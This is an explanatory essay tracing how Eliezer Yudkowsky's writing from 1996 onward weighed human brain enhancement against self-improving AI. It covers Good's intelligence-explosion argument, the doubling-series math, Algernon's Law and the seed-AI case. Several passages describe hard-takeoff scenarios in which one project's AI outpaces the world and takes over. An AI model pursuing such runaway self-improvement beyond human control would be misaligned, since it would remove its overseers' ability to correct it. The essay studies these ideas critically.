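# Intelligence augmentation and the intelligence explosion in Yudkowsky's writing, from 1996 to 2026

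## Intelligence explosions, and the two routes to a smarter mind

Intelligence augmentation means improving people's ability to solve problems, through tools, drugs, surgery, implants or genetics. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback process in which each mind designs a smarter one, until the newest is far more intelligent than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), has written about both since 1996, and his view of how they relate has changed more than once. The underlying argument dates from before he was born.

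### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good had a version of it by 1959, according to Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject. Alan Turing had remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". But the passage people quote is a single paragraph by Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Taken apart, it goes like this:

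1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, the process repeats, and human intelligence is left far behind.

Step 3 needs a small inference that Good left unstated. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that people designed the first machine, so if it is better than people at designing machines, it can design one better than itself.

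Good's paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean any of this as a warning. He thought it more likely than not that one would exist by the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess that the machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" looks rather good now. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often stop just before that condition, as Chalmers's does.

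The argument for an intelligence explosion relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if smarter systems turn out not to be better designers, or if returns diminish. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10 percent gain that yields only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would keep increasing, but the total gain would level off at about 21 percent.

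Yudkowsky (2007), in a short essay on rival ideas of "the singularity" (the popular name for the arrival of smarter-than-human minds), wrote that a runaway requires each improvement to trigger on average more than 1.000 further improvements of similar size, just as a nuclear explosion requires each fission to trigger more than one further fission. If this number, the multiplication factor *k*, is below 1, the chain dies out. Good's paragraph contains no argument that *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that the rate of improvement is hard to estimate, because each advance makes AI a better researcher but the easiest advances come first. They still expected a high rate, partly because humans are merely the first species clever enough to build a technological civilization, and possibly the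 dumbest that could. This is a reason to think that minds could be much smarter than ours, but a weaker reason to think that AI would improve quickly.

### A loop made of people

The four steps don't require the designer to be a machine. Suppose a surgeon or a geneticist makes some people considerably smarter, and some of those people go into brain science. They find better enhancements than their predecessors could, the next cohort finds better ones still, and Good's reasoning applies to humans as it does to machines. Yudkowsky's own 2007 statement of the intelligence explosion used the example of humans with brain-computer interfaces, who would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. Although he had been working on AI for years by then, he evidently did not think the loop was limited to AI.

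Chalmers agrees that enhanced brains "suggest a potential intelligence explosion", but says that as long as the system keeps a biological core, its processing speed is limited and so, perhaps, is what its architecture can do. He therefore suspects that brain enhancement is "at best a first stage", after which somebody either removes the biological core or designs a wholly new kind of system.

The reservation about speed matters because better hardware would make machine minds faster with little extra effort, while neurons do not get faster this way. Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computer designers run on the processors they design, and that each doubling of speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers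 now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and an endless series of doublings would fit within four years. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but only at speeds far above where it began.

Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth cannot shoot up towards infinity at a fixed date unless the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, which Ord calls the generation time, shrinks rapidly towards zero. This holds however large the improvement per round. Ord is writing about AI, but the constraint is more severe for people. A child born from an altered embryo needs two decades or more to become a researcher, so three rounds of genetic enhancement take at least sixty years. Operating on adults would be quicker, though they would still have to recover, learn their field and run experiments at the pace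 of the physical world. Enhancement could therefore satisfy every step of Good's argument, with *k* well above 1, and still not look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

### Vinge's other road

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the word "singularity" into wide use, and he also gave the human route its first prominent defence in this debate. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper first presented at a symposium that a NASA laboratory sponsored, listed these ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive:

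- Computers "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The interface between a computer and its user becomes so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Every route except the biological one depends on better computer hardware. Based on the hardware trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

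He contrasted the usual picture of an AI project with what he called Intelligence Amplification, or IA. He used the name for networks and interfaces in particular, while "augmentation", now the more common term, also covers biology. People everywhere were doing this work, he complained, without recognizing it as IA. He argued that whenever people get better access to information, or better means of passing it on, they have in some sense gained intelligence. He thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

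Vinge also thought IA "a much easier road" than pure AI. He argued that the hardest development problems are already solved in humans, and that building on what we are should be easier than first figuring out what that is and then building machines to match. The argument is attractive, but it overlooks that having a working brain doesn't mean knowing how to modify it, and an evolved brain comes with no design documents. AI also turned out not to need the understanding that Vinge assumed, since engineers now train large neural networks without first working out what a human mind is.

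The projects Vinge listed get harder as they get closer to the brain. The easier ones include teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, and software that helps a group of people think together. He thought direct links into the brain were feasible at low data rates, and that even 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only through menus. Tapping the optic nerve might give a million bits per second, but would require knowing the fine structure of the visual system and placing a large web of electrodes very precisely. He considered it vastly harder to add a new high-bandwidth path to the ones already in the brain, and suggested starting with animal embryos so that the brain could grow up around the connection.

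He had hoped that augmentation would be clearly safer, since it lets people take part in what comes next, but he was not convinced that it was. Enhancing individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", he wrote, and humans have millions of years of deadly competition behind them. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one "based on fang and talon". He still recommended considering IA alongside AI, because it might give people more options. His worry is a serious one for anyone who proposes enhanced humans as the safe alternative, as Yudkowsky eventually did.

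### What counts as augmentation

Vinge puts chess teams and embryo experiments under one name, though they are very different. Chalmers's list of ways to enhance a mind is just as mixed: genetics, drugs, surgery, education, implants, and an "extended mind" made by surrounding the brain with an increasingly sophisticated environment. Sorting these methods by what they change removes much of the confusion.

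Better tools change what a brain has to work with. Writing, search engines and Vinge's workstation are examples. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of such aids to thought. Tools are cheap to copy and everyone can have them, but they don't change the mind that uses them.

Better training changes what a brain has learned. Schooling does this, and so does deliberate practice at reasoning, which most of Yudkowsky's essays of the 2000s were meant to teach. Like all learning, training alters the connections in the brain, but it doesn't change the machinery that does the learning.

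Drugs, surgery, implants and genetic changes can alter that machinery by changing the brain itself. If such an enhancement made people better at inventing enhancements, it would close Good's loop, as a self-improving AI would. Both Yudkowsky's first proposal, in 1996, and the one he has advocated since 2022 are for enhancements of this kind.

The borders are somewhat blurry. An implant that only passes text to and from a computer is a tool inside the skull, whereas one that took over some memory or reasoning would change the brain itself. Still, evidence for one kind of augmentation rarely applies to another. Knowing that software makes programmers faster, for example, is very little help in predicting whether editing genes would make better mathematicians.

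### Yudkowsky and the Sequences

Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 and formerly called the Singularity Institute. Haggstrom (2013), a mathematician outside the institute, calls it Yudkowsky's brainchild. Opinions of him differ a good deal. A book that MIRI published calls him the foremost researcher on recursive self-improvement and on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with reliably benevolent motives. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* counted him among smart people who believe preposterous things.

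The Sequences are the essays Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009. They first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. According to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded the community site Less Wrong in early March 2009 and seeded it with his old posts. An edited selection came out in 2015 as the ebook *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. Most of the essays are about evidence, bias, language and how to change one's mind. Those relevant to smarter minds mainly appeared between June 2008 and January 2009.

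In *Optimization and the Singularity*, posted on 23 June 2008, Yudkowsky described intelligence without using IQ scores. He treated a mind's power as its ability to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. For example, randomly rearranging a car's atoms will almost never produce something that travels, but an engineer can find one of the rare arrangements that do.

His debate with Hanson followed in November and December. Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another until the company can more or less take over the world. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He then cited Engelbart as the nearest real case and asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better. Yudkowsky published his central replies, *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff*, on 1 and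 2 December. They debated again in person in June 2011, and in 2013 MIRI collected the exchange in an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

The Fun Theory posts began on 17 December 2008, just after the debate, and ran through January. They are about what sort of future would be worth living in, which includes what people might become. One of them, "Growing Up is Hard", contains Yudkowsky's main argument that human brains are hard to upgrade. LessWrong's *Original Sequences*, an index of the named series, lists the Fun Theory posts but not the takeoff posts, so someone reading through the index will find this argument but miss the case for AI that Yudkowsky had made a month earlier.

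In these writings, a *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Chalmers suggests that "far" means at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

*Recursive self-improvement* is improvement that raises a mind's ability to make further improvements to itself. Learning more facts improves a student, but acquiring a better memory would also make all later learning easier, perhaps including learning how to get a better memory still. Yudkowsky calls an AI designed to improve itself this way, by understanding and rewriting its own design, a *seed AI*. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" more loosely, for any case of AI helping to build better AI, even where people still do almost all of the work. Recursive self-improvement is already happening under Ord's definition, but it is much less clear whether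 it is happening under the stricter one.

A *hard takeoff*, or "FOOM", is an intelligence explosion so fast, and so confined to one project, that the rest of the world cannot keep up. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* puts the duration at minutes, days or months. Yudkowsky gives no figure in *Hard Takeoff* (2008) because he thinks real life would involve too many jumps and bottlenecks for anyone to calculate the course. Speed and confinement are separate claims, since an explosion could be fast but spread across a whole economy. Much of Hanson's argument in the debate was against the idea that one small team could pull away from everyone else. The 2007 essay separates the strong claim of a FOOM from the milder claim that smarter minds would work on making themselves smarter, so a reader can accept the milder claim and reject the strong one.

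In 1996 Yudkowsky proposed enhancing the human brain by surgery, as a way to reach superintelligence sooner. Over the following decade he gave up that plan in favor of AI, and he later called everything he had dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete". By the end of the Sequences he was arguing both that brains are hard to improve and that AI would reach superintelligence first. Since 2022 he has returned to enhancing people, now as an alternative to building superintelligent AI. A reader commenting on *Hard Takeoff* in 2008 had already imagined something close to this, in which people made smarter by drugs, but unable to improve themselves further quickly, might share our values well enough to solve the problem of Friendly AI for us.

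## The 1996 proposal to enhance the brain by surgery

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced two essays to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In *Sites* (1996), his message of 18 November, he described "Staring into the Singularity" as an attempt to show how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be. The essay also offered an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. "Algernon's Law" was a practical guide to making people smarter with the technology of the day.

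Reading Vernor Vinge had prompted Yudkowsky's interest in the subject a few months earlier. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that history would reach a point where the world passes beyond our understanding. He agreed at once, then thought that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. By 1998 he thought that *Staring into the Singularity* had got large parts of the subject wrong.

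The two essays belong to one plan. Yudkowsky told the list that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, a premise that covers enhanced people as well as machines. *Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996, revised 1999) went further and said the Singularity depended on a coming "Age of Neurohackers". Surgery on human brains was supposed to help bring about the Singularity.

### The doubling series

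The best-known argument in "Staring", though, is about computers. Yudkowsky had already posted it to the list by 17 November, when Hanson (1996) quoted it in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* to object to it. It is the speed explosion that Chalmers traces to Solomonoff. In Yudkowsky's version, computer power doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them, and goes to infinity four years after computers reach human equivalence. Yudkowsky kept this argument through later revisions of the essay. In *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked what happens to the doubling of computer speeds when AIs do the research. Papworth (2005) quoted the answer, along with an estimated date of 2021, in the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*.

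The total of four calendar years (2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) depends on the initial doubling time. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts the doubling time at eighteen months, which would make the total three years. If the researchers moved onto faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, an initial doubling time of two years would give a total of about 2.9 years.

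The sum is correct, but it rests on several unstated assumptions. One is that hardware can improve without limit. It can't, which rules out infinite speed but matters less to the practical conclusion. If physics allowed only forty more doublings, the researchers would still become about a trillion times faster within four years. Yudkowsky's claim to the list that recursive doubling could outrun any task, no matter how the task scales up, does fail, because it requires unlimited doublings.

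The assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of work matters more. If each doubling instead takes *r* times as much work as the one before, it takes *r*/2 times as much calendar time, and the total is 4/(2 − *r*) years, provided *r* is below 2.

| Work per doubling, relative to the previous one | Calendar years for successive doublings | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | 4 years |
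| 1.5 times | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | 8 years |
| 2 times | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | No finite total; ordinary exponential growth |
| 2.5 times | 2, 2.5, 3.13, 3.91 … | No finite total; growth keeps slowing |

A mathematical singularity requires the difficulty of research to rise more slowly than the speed of the researchers. The difficulty might rise that slowly, but the series gives no reason to believe it does.

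It also requires every part of the work to speed up together. If each new generation of chips needs six months of factory construction that faster thinking cannot shorten, no doubling will take less than six months. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, an essay from his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers would cut an eighteen-month doubling time only to about seventeen months, because computing power was not what limited them. This guess doesn't refute the series, since those engineers still thought at human speed, but it does suggest that much of chip research depends on things other than computing power.

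Hanson made two one-sentence objections in 1996: computer power is not the same as smartness, and Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power would double every two subjective years. In the same thread, Leitl (1996) disputed Yudkowsky's starting point, arguing that progress in computing came in jumps and had already begun to saturate. The claim of saturation was premature by decades. The table shows why Hanson's request for a more detailed argument was reasonable.

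"Staring" distinguished smartness from speed, in a passage that Yudkowsky (1996) quoted to the list in December in *Re: Singularity-worship*. It defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. In a "Perceptual Transcend", everything a mind could previously invent becomes obvious to it, and everything it could comprehend becomes obvious in retrospect. After one such step, a mind would take in all of human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought that enough computing power would make this fairly easy to engineer, and he admitted that he had invented the concept in about thirty seconds. The passage vividly describes what being much smarter might be like, but the engineering claim has very little support, because nobody knew how to turn computing power into that kind of perception.

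The same message shows why he was in a hurry. He argued that a mind that questions all its goals will look for one that justifies itself, and that if human lives have objective meaning, the mind will find that out and act on it. He concluded that the "Powers", as he called superintelligent beings, would be ethical and would not kill us. He said he did not care what became of us if our lives turned out to have no meaning. On this view, delay gained nothing, and enhanced humans were useful because they would bring about superintelligence sooner. He has proposed them as a safer alternative to AI since 2022, but he did not do so then.

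### A rule about simple improvements

*Algernon's Law* begins by defining the law as "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." In Daniel Keyes's story "Flowers for Algernon", surgery makes a mouse called Algernon and then a man called Charlie brilliant, but the effect later reverses. Clark (1996), in *Algernon's Law ?*, quoted Yudkowsky's complaint that it never occurred to Charlie that if simple surgery could raise intelligence with no downside, a natural mutation would have done the same long ago.

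Yudkowsky's fuller reasoning runs as follows:

1. The human brain expanded enormously in recent evolution, and most of its ways of processing information are probably new.
2. New mechanisms have had little time to become dependent on one another, so evolution should still be able to change them without breaking everything else.
3. Even so, evolution now seems to manage at best a slow rise in average intelligence. The major natural mutations appear to have occurred already.
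4. If some simple mutation would still make people far smarter, it must therefore have side effects that make it a net disadvantage, or it would have spread.

The argument is sensible, but its first and third steps are in tension. Yudkowsky held that the brain is in evolutionary flux and also that it is at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it. But a brain that changed a great deal quite recently has not obviously run out of simple improvements.

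Clark, a reader on the list, answered that helpful mutations do occur, but very rarely, and that nature has not found every good idea. Another correspondent asked how anyone could know that a mutation doubling the neurons in the cortex would not help enormously. The correspondent argued that Lucy, a small-brained human ancestor known from a fossil, could have predicted from the absence of such mutations that brains would never grow, and added that the real limit had perhaps been the size of the mother's pelvis. In *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (1996), Yudkowsky replied that he thought his essay had said the same about the pelvis, and that his law was not absolute. His main point was that nobody should expect to put an electrode into a brain and get a superhuman.

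Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is a much weaker claim than a law. He compared it to Murphy's Law, which engineers find useful without thinking it is always true, and wrote that Algernon's Law "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident". Anyone proposing an enhancement has to explain why evolution has not already made it. This requirement has lasted better than the rest of the essay. Bostrom and Sandberg later developed an academic version in *The Wisdom of Nature*, and recent writing such as *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* still treats the law as a constraint.

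### Ways around it

Yudkowsky wanted to use the law to find enhancements that would work, so he looked for explanations of why evolution might have missed them.

Evolution has trouble producing changes that help only in combination. Suppose that three changes to the brain would be a great improvement together, but each would be harmful alone. Natural selection would remove each one as it appeared and would need an immense time to assemble the set, while a designer could plan all three and make them at once. Hook made a similar point on the list in 1997, in *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, that everything has to evolve by step-by-step improvements. This seems the most solid loophole in principle, but it is also the hardest to use, because the designer must understand the brain well enough to predict how the changes will interact.

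People also have resources that evolution lacked. Yudkowsky mentioned fast computers and more storage than the genome provides, and later added medical care and plentiful energy.

What benefits our genes can also differ from what benefits us. Evolution selects for reproduction, but a person may happily accept a change that leads to fewer children. Yudkowsky wanted to remove some of the evolved "leashes and goads" that pull people away from their own projects.

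Finally, a society can use minds that would have been a liability in a small tribe. Someone with one extraordinary ability and several severe weaknesses might not have survived among predators, but today could solve problems that nobody else can, while other people make up for the weaknesses. Yudkowsky thought this would raise humanity's collective intelligence, even if the person's own average ability fell.

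### What he wanted to change

The method he called Specialization relies on the last of these loopholes. He pictured the mind as a set of modules, each with its own neurons, which cannot quickly be reassigned to other work. Keeping one module very active, especially in childhood, would lead the brain to give it more neurons at the expense of its neighbours. Abilities such as reasoning about causes have no clear location in the brain, but emotions often do, so he proposed activating an ability indirectly, by stimulating an emotion that calls it up.

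Some of the proposal had evidence behind it. Heavy use can enlarge the area of cortex that a function occupies, and brain damage had shown that some emotional functions are fairly localized. The link between emotions and abilities was a guess, which Yudkowsky labelled "The Key Hypothesis". He proposed that despair activates causal analysis, frustration the design of complex combinations, enthusiasm short-term planning, and joy at success the forming of new concepts. He called these correlations tentative and described his explanations for them as rationalizations. He had no evidence that strengthening a module in this way would take it past the best natural human performance, and he wrote that there was basically no way to predict the side effects. The method needed children as subjects. He insisted on their informed consent, but a child can hardly give informed consent to a permanent change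 whose effects nobody can describe. He also suggested a legal alternative, which was to search for people who already had such minds.

He also wanted to re-engineer emotions. People get bored and burn out, but he saw no reason in principle why mental energy should run out. He thought boredom evolved to stop people from spending too much effort on goals that don't help spread their genes. If so, removing it might make an adult far more productive without increasing raw ability.

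Here he had some real observations to work from. He had learned from the writer David Pearce that tuberculosis patients taking the drug iproniazid in 1951 became unusually happy. Experimenters had also found that rats able to stimulate their own pleasure centres would do so until they starved. Both cases show that chemistry or electricity can alter motivation. Neither comes close to showing that a person could direct that motivation into years of careful thinking, and the rat experiments, if anything, suggest that a person could not.

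Yudkowsky also thought that a surgeon could not simply remove frustration, because it may be part of how people solve problems. A Sphex wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow, then goes in to inspect. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp drags it back and inspects again. In one case a wasp did this forty times. A person would get frustrated and try something else. Yudkowsky proposed intercepting the brain's signals so that frustration would still prompt new ideas but not produce boredom. This would require a wiring diagram of human emotion, which nobody had, and he admitted the job was far harder than Specialization.

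The change he was most excited about was a way to switch off rationalization, or at least to warn people when they were doing it. Winning an argument brings status whether or not the argument is right, so evolution should have favoured people who sincerely believe convenient falsehoods. He thought the brain probably has special modules for explaining away flaws, and that disabling them would increase intelligence as much as everything else in the essay combined. He expected the change to be reversible, cheap and suitable for adults, and thought thousands of scientists could have it.

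People certainly rationalize, but Yudkowsky conjectured that they do it with a separate piece of brain machinery that could be switched off while leaving the rest of reasoning intact. His main evidence was that his own rationalizing had a distinct "feel", and that learning to notice it accounted for half of his problem-solving ability. If that is right, he got the benefit through practice, without surgery. Yet the essay dismisses practice. He thought that two and a half millennia of better ways of thinking had achieved little, apart from science and Socrates, because changing the contents of a mind does not change its rules. A decade later he was writing the Sequences, which try to teach readers to notice their own rationalizations.

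### His case that he was an example

Yudkowsky believed he was an Algernon himself, a person whose mental enhancement comes with drawbacks. He called his type a "Countersphexist", after the Sphex wasp. In his account, a part of his brain constantly produced the feeling that something isn't working and that he should try something else. He thought this made him unusually good at causal analysis, at combining small parts into a design and at spotting flaws, but bad at everyday planning and at forming new concepts. It also left him with very little mental energy. He distinguished this account from the speculation elsewhere in the essay, writing that here "I report and deduce".

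Yudkowsky's case began with his score on the SAT, the American college admissions test, which he took at eleven as part of a talent search. He scored 1410 out of 1600, and the organizers' report placed him second among 8,000 seventh-graders and in the 99.9998th percentile. After publishing the essay, he realized that he should have been compared with sixth-graders because he had skipped a grade, and he called the statistics "totally worthless". Only about 600 sixth-graders had taken the test, and their top score seemed to be around 1200.

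Yudkowsky kept the argument despite this. He estimated that his score was four to six standard deviations above the mean, and settled on odds of at least one in five million. But on a normal curve, about one person in 30,000 scores at least four standard deviations above the mean, and about one in a billion scores at least six. That range is too wide to support a figure of one in five million. This matters because he then used the figure to argue that ordinary variation was an unlikely explanation.

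A rare score doesn't need a special cause. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that at one in five million, more than a thousand living people would reach his level by ordinary variation. So he also cited a loss of mental energy at about twelve, so complete that he could no longer get through a morning at school. He was diagnosed with depression but rejected the diagnosis because he felt no despair or worthlessness. He reasoned that two such improbable things in one person probably have a single cause, and that one disturbance in the brain would explain both.

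Looking for a common cause is reasonable, but clever children also get ill, and many things besides a rewired emotion can drain a twelve-year-old of energy. The rest of his evidence was a list of strengths and weaknesses that he put into words only after thinking of the theory, which he conceded made them suspect. He also reported that his right hand, but not his left, had trembled during a break from Ritalin, and he took this as a glaring sign of a problem on one side of the brain. One lopsided tremor after a drug known to cause tremors is weak evidence. His explanation could be true, but the essay gives no good reason to prefer it to the possibility that he was a very bright child with an unexplained illness.

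Yudkowsky collected other possible examples, including dyslexia and manic depression, with varying confidence. He thought one was unanswerable: hyperlexia, in which children read words remarkably early but have trouble understanding speech and dealing with people. Hyperlexia does look like a trade-off between abilities, but partly because a child who reads early and has no such difficulties isn't counted as hyperlexic. In the general population, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as Yudkowsky himself did in mathematics and verbal reasoning. One would expect the opposite if abilities mostly competed for the same neurons.

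### The argument over smart drugs

In May 1997 the list was discussing nootropics, drugs meant to improve thinking. Anders Sandberg had written that a nootropic with only good effects was very unlikely. Another member, Carl Feynman, replied that Algernon's Law made it impossible. This overstated the law. Michael Bowling (1997) objected in *Algernon and Nootropics* that even if the law is right, it implies only that an enhancement puts a person's genes at a disadvantage, and does not limit how much smarter the person can get. Many enhancements might have no drawbacks that their users care about.

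In *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1997) replied by distinguishing the drawbacks that could have kept evolution from making an improvement. A genius might be lynched by an angry mob, or might realize that there are more important things in life than reproducing. He thought science-fiction writers overrated this possibility. The body might also be unable to support the improvement. Larger brains would not fit through the birth canal, and neurons that ran twice as fast for eight times the energy would have been ruinous for our ancestors, though modern medicine could probably manage them. In these cases Bowling is right, and a person today might get the benefit without the drawback.

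But Yudkowsky considered trade-offs between mental abilities to be the main point of the law, and these harm the person as well as their reproductive success. A drug that improves one kind of thinking by depriving another of resources also harms people who don't want children. The disagreement is therefore about which kind of disadvantage has limited human intelligence, and neither side had data on that.

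The law doesn't help much in predicting where a trade-off will appear. When list members discussed ampakines, experimental drugs that strengthen certain signals between neurons, Yudkowsky guessed "strictly offhand" that they would impair memory for sequences of events and skills like catching a ball. Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Ampakines*, replied by citing the researchers' tests, which involved crossing out digits on a page and tapping fingers quickly. Neither test measures the abilities Yudkowsky had named. Because there would always be another ability to check, the claim that a trade-off exists somewhere is very hard to refute.

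To show why trade-offs between abilities should lose more than they gain, Yudkowsky compared thinking to searching a tree of possibilities. If each possibility takes one neuron, a tree with two branches at each step needs about 1,000 neurons to go ten steps deep. Doubling the neurons adds only one step, a 10 percent gain. With four branches at each step, ten steps need about a million neurons, and doubling them adds only half a step. So if one ability took over all the neurons of another, the first would improve slightly and the second would disappear.

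Real brains probably don't search every branch like this, and Yudkowsky offered the example only for the sake of discussion. If it is roughly accurate, though, it counts against specialization, his favourite method. Specialization would move neurons from one module to another, and was supposed to raise an ability beyond what anyone had ever reached. By his arithmetic, the person would have a large deficit in one ability and only a barely noticeable improvement in the other.

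He suggested more promising ways around the law, such as adding neurons, speeding them up or restoring a child's capacity to learn, since these increase the brain's resources. But he kept his original proposal as an option, which was to lock one ability at a high level and accept whatever that did to the rest of the brain. He asked the other members whether they would give up the ability to understand *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and self-reference, to become the world's greatest designer of program architectures, if reaching the Singularity required someone that good.

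## Why Yudkowsky turned from enhancing people to building AI, 1998–2006

By 1997 Yudkowsky wanted an enhanced person to design programs. A year later he expected the programs to matter far more than the person. In September 1998 Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians list, wrote that the Singularity in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* seems to happen when people link their minds together, without advanced AI. Yudkowsky agreed in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* and named other Vinge stories about enhanced people. But he thought enhancement was great for stories mainly because it is slow. "In real life," he wrote, "I expect the Singularity to occur due to AI."

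Yudkowsky called enhancement a two-stage cycle, in which technology makes people smarter and the smarter people then have to invent better technology. An AI that improves itself does this in one step. The surgical methods he had proposed also needed years of lead time, and they had to begin in infancy to be really effective. Two years earlier he had said that the Singularity depended on the "Specialists" he hoped to create. He now thought that a few of them might write the last lines of code, but that they would not themselves be the Singularity.

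This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because AI development is also a two-stage cycle while people do the work. It becomes a one-step cycle only when an AI is about as good at designing AI as its makers are. Yudkowsky was comparing a slow cycle that might start fairly soon with a fast one whose starting date nobody knew.

Yudkowsky objected to how long enhancement would take, but he had not decided it was impossible. In 2002, when someone on the list asked what had happened to Algernon's Law, he replied in *Re: improvement via evolution* that the law was no cause for despair, and that it doesn't take much thinking to work around it.

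### Racing nanotechnology

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) named AI as the best candidate for creating the Singularity and nanotechnology as the most likely cause of human extinction. He expected armies to use nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that build things atom by atom, and he thought nanotechnological weapons would destroy the world if nobody intervened. He therefore wanted a finished AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005.

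Yudkowsky compared the routes by estimating when each technology would arrive if progress continued at the same rate and none of the others arrived first. "Uploading" means scanning a brain and running it as a program.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (even odds) |
| Adults re-engineered to be more rational | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a brain to a computer | 2020 |
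| People modified as children start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |

These dates don't obviously favour AI. Re-engineered adults come five years before it, although they were only supposed to be more rational, not superintelligent, and the headbands come in the same year as AI. Yudkowsky based his choice on how much people could speed up each technology. AI was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate, so moving it from 2020 to 2010 seemed plausible, while bringing uploading forward by thirty years seemed basically impossible.

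Yudkowsky planned to speed up AI by starting an industry. Volunteers would build an open-source AI architecture, and companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and debug. Their improvements would feed back into the project until a small team could run the final program on rented supercomputers. He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start. He was also prepared to fight any regulation of AI, and to evade it if he lost. Soon after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he declared much of the plan obsolete because he now thought a private team could do the whole job with fewer resources.

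Yudkowsky kept enhancement in the plan as a fallback. If nanotechnology came before AI, someone might attach tiny devices to a volunteer's neurons, hoping to make the volunteer able to program an AI or otherwise rescue the situation. But he recognized that nanotechnological weapons would probably arrive first, because devices that work safely inside a living body are much harder to make than weapons that work in the open air.

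This argument depends mostly on the deadline. Such weapons did not exist in 2010 and do not exist now. Without them, the plan would still give a reason to expect AI before uploading, but much less reason to rush or to dismiss a route that takes thirty years.

### What a seed AI has that a brain lacks

The AI in the plan was a seed AI, which would start out less intelligent than a human and redesign itself to become smarter. Yudkowsky thought programming would suit such a mind unusually well. People have a visual cortex, a part of the brain specialized for seeing, but nothing comparable for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter. An AI could have a "codic cortex", which would make it good at programming, the skill it needed to improve itself. His best existing example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done some original work in game-playing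 and chip design. Eurisko is weak evidence, though, because it had come nowhere near redesigning itself into a general intelligence.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gives reasons to expect AI to pass far beyond the human level quickly, including self-improvement, added hardware and the speed of transistors compared with neurons. The table lists the main advantages of a seed AI beside the matching limits on a brain, and shows how today's neural networks compare.

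| Seed AI | Human brain | Today's neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Can read and edit its own code | Has no design documents and cannot rewire itself at will | Training code is readable, but what the network has learned is mostly a mass of numbers that researchers only partly understand |
| Has separate modules, so a change to one need not upset the rest | Has parts that evolved together and depend on one another | Learned functions overlap and are hard to separate |
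| Can copy itself exactly | Cannot be copied or restored from a backup | Copying is easy |
| Can use more hardware | Has to fit in a skull and live on a body's energy | More hardware helps, especially in training a new model |
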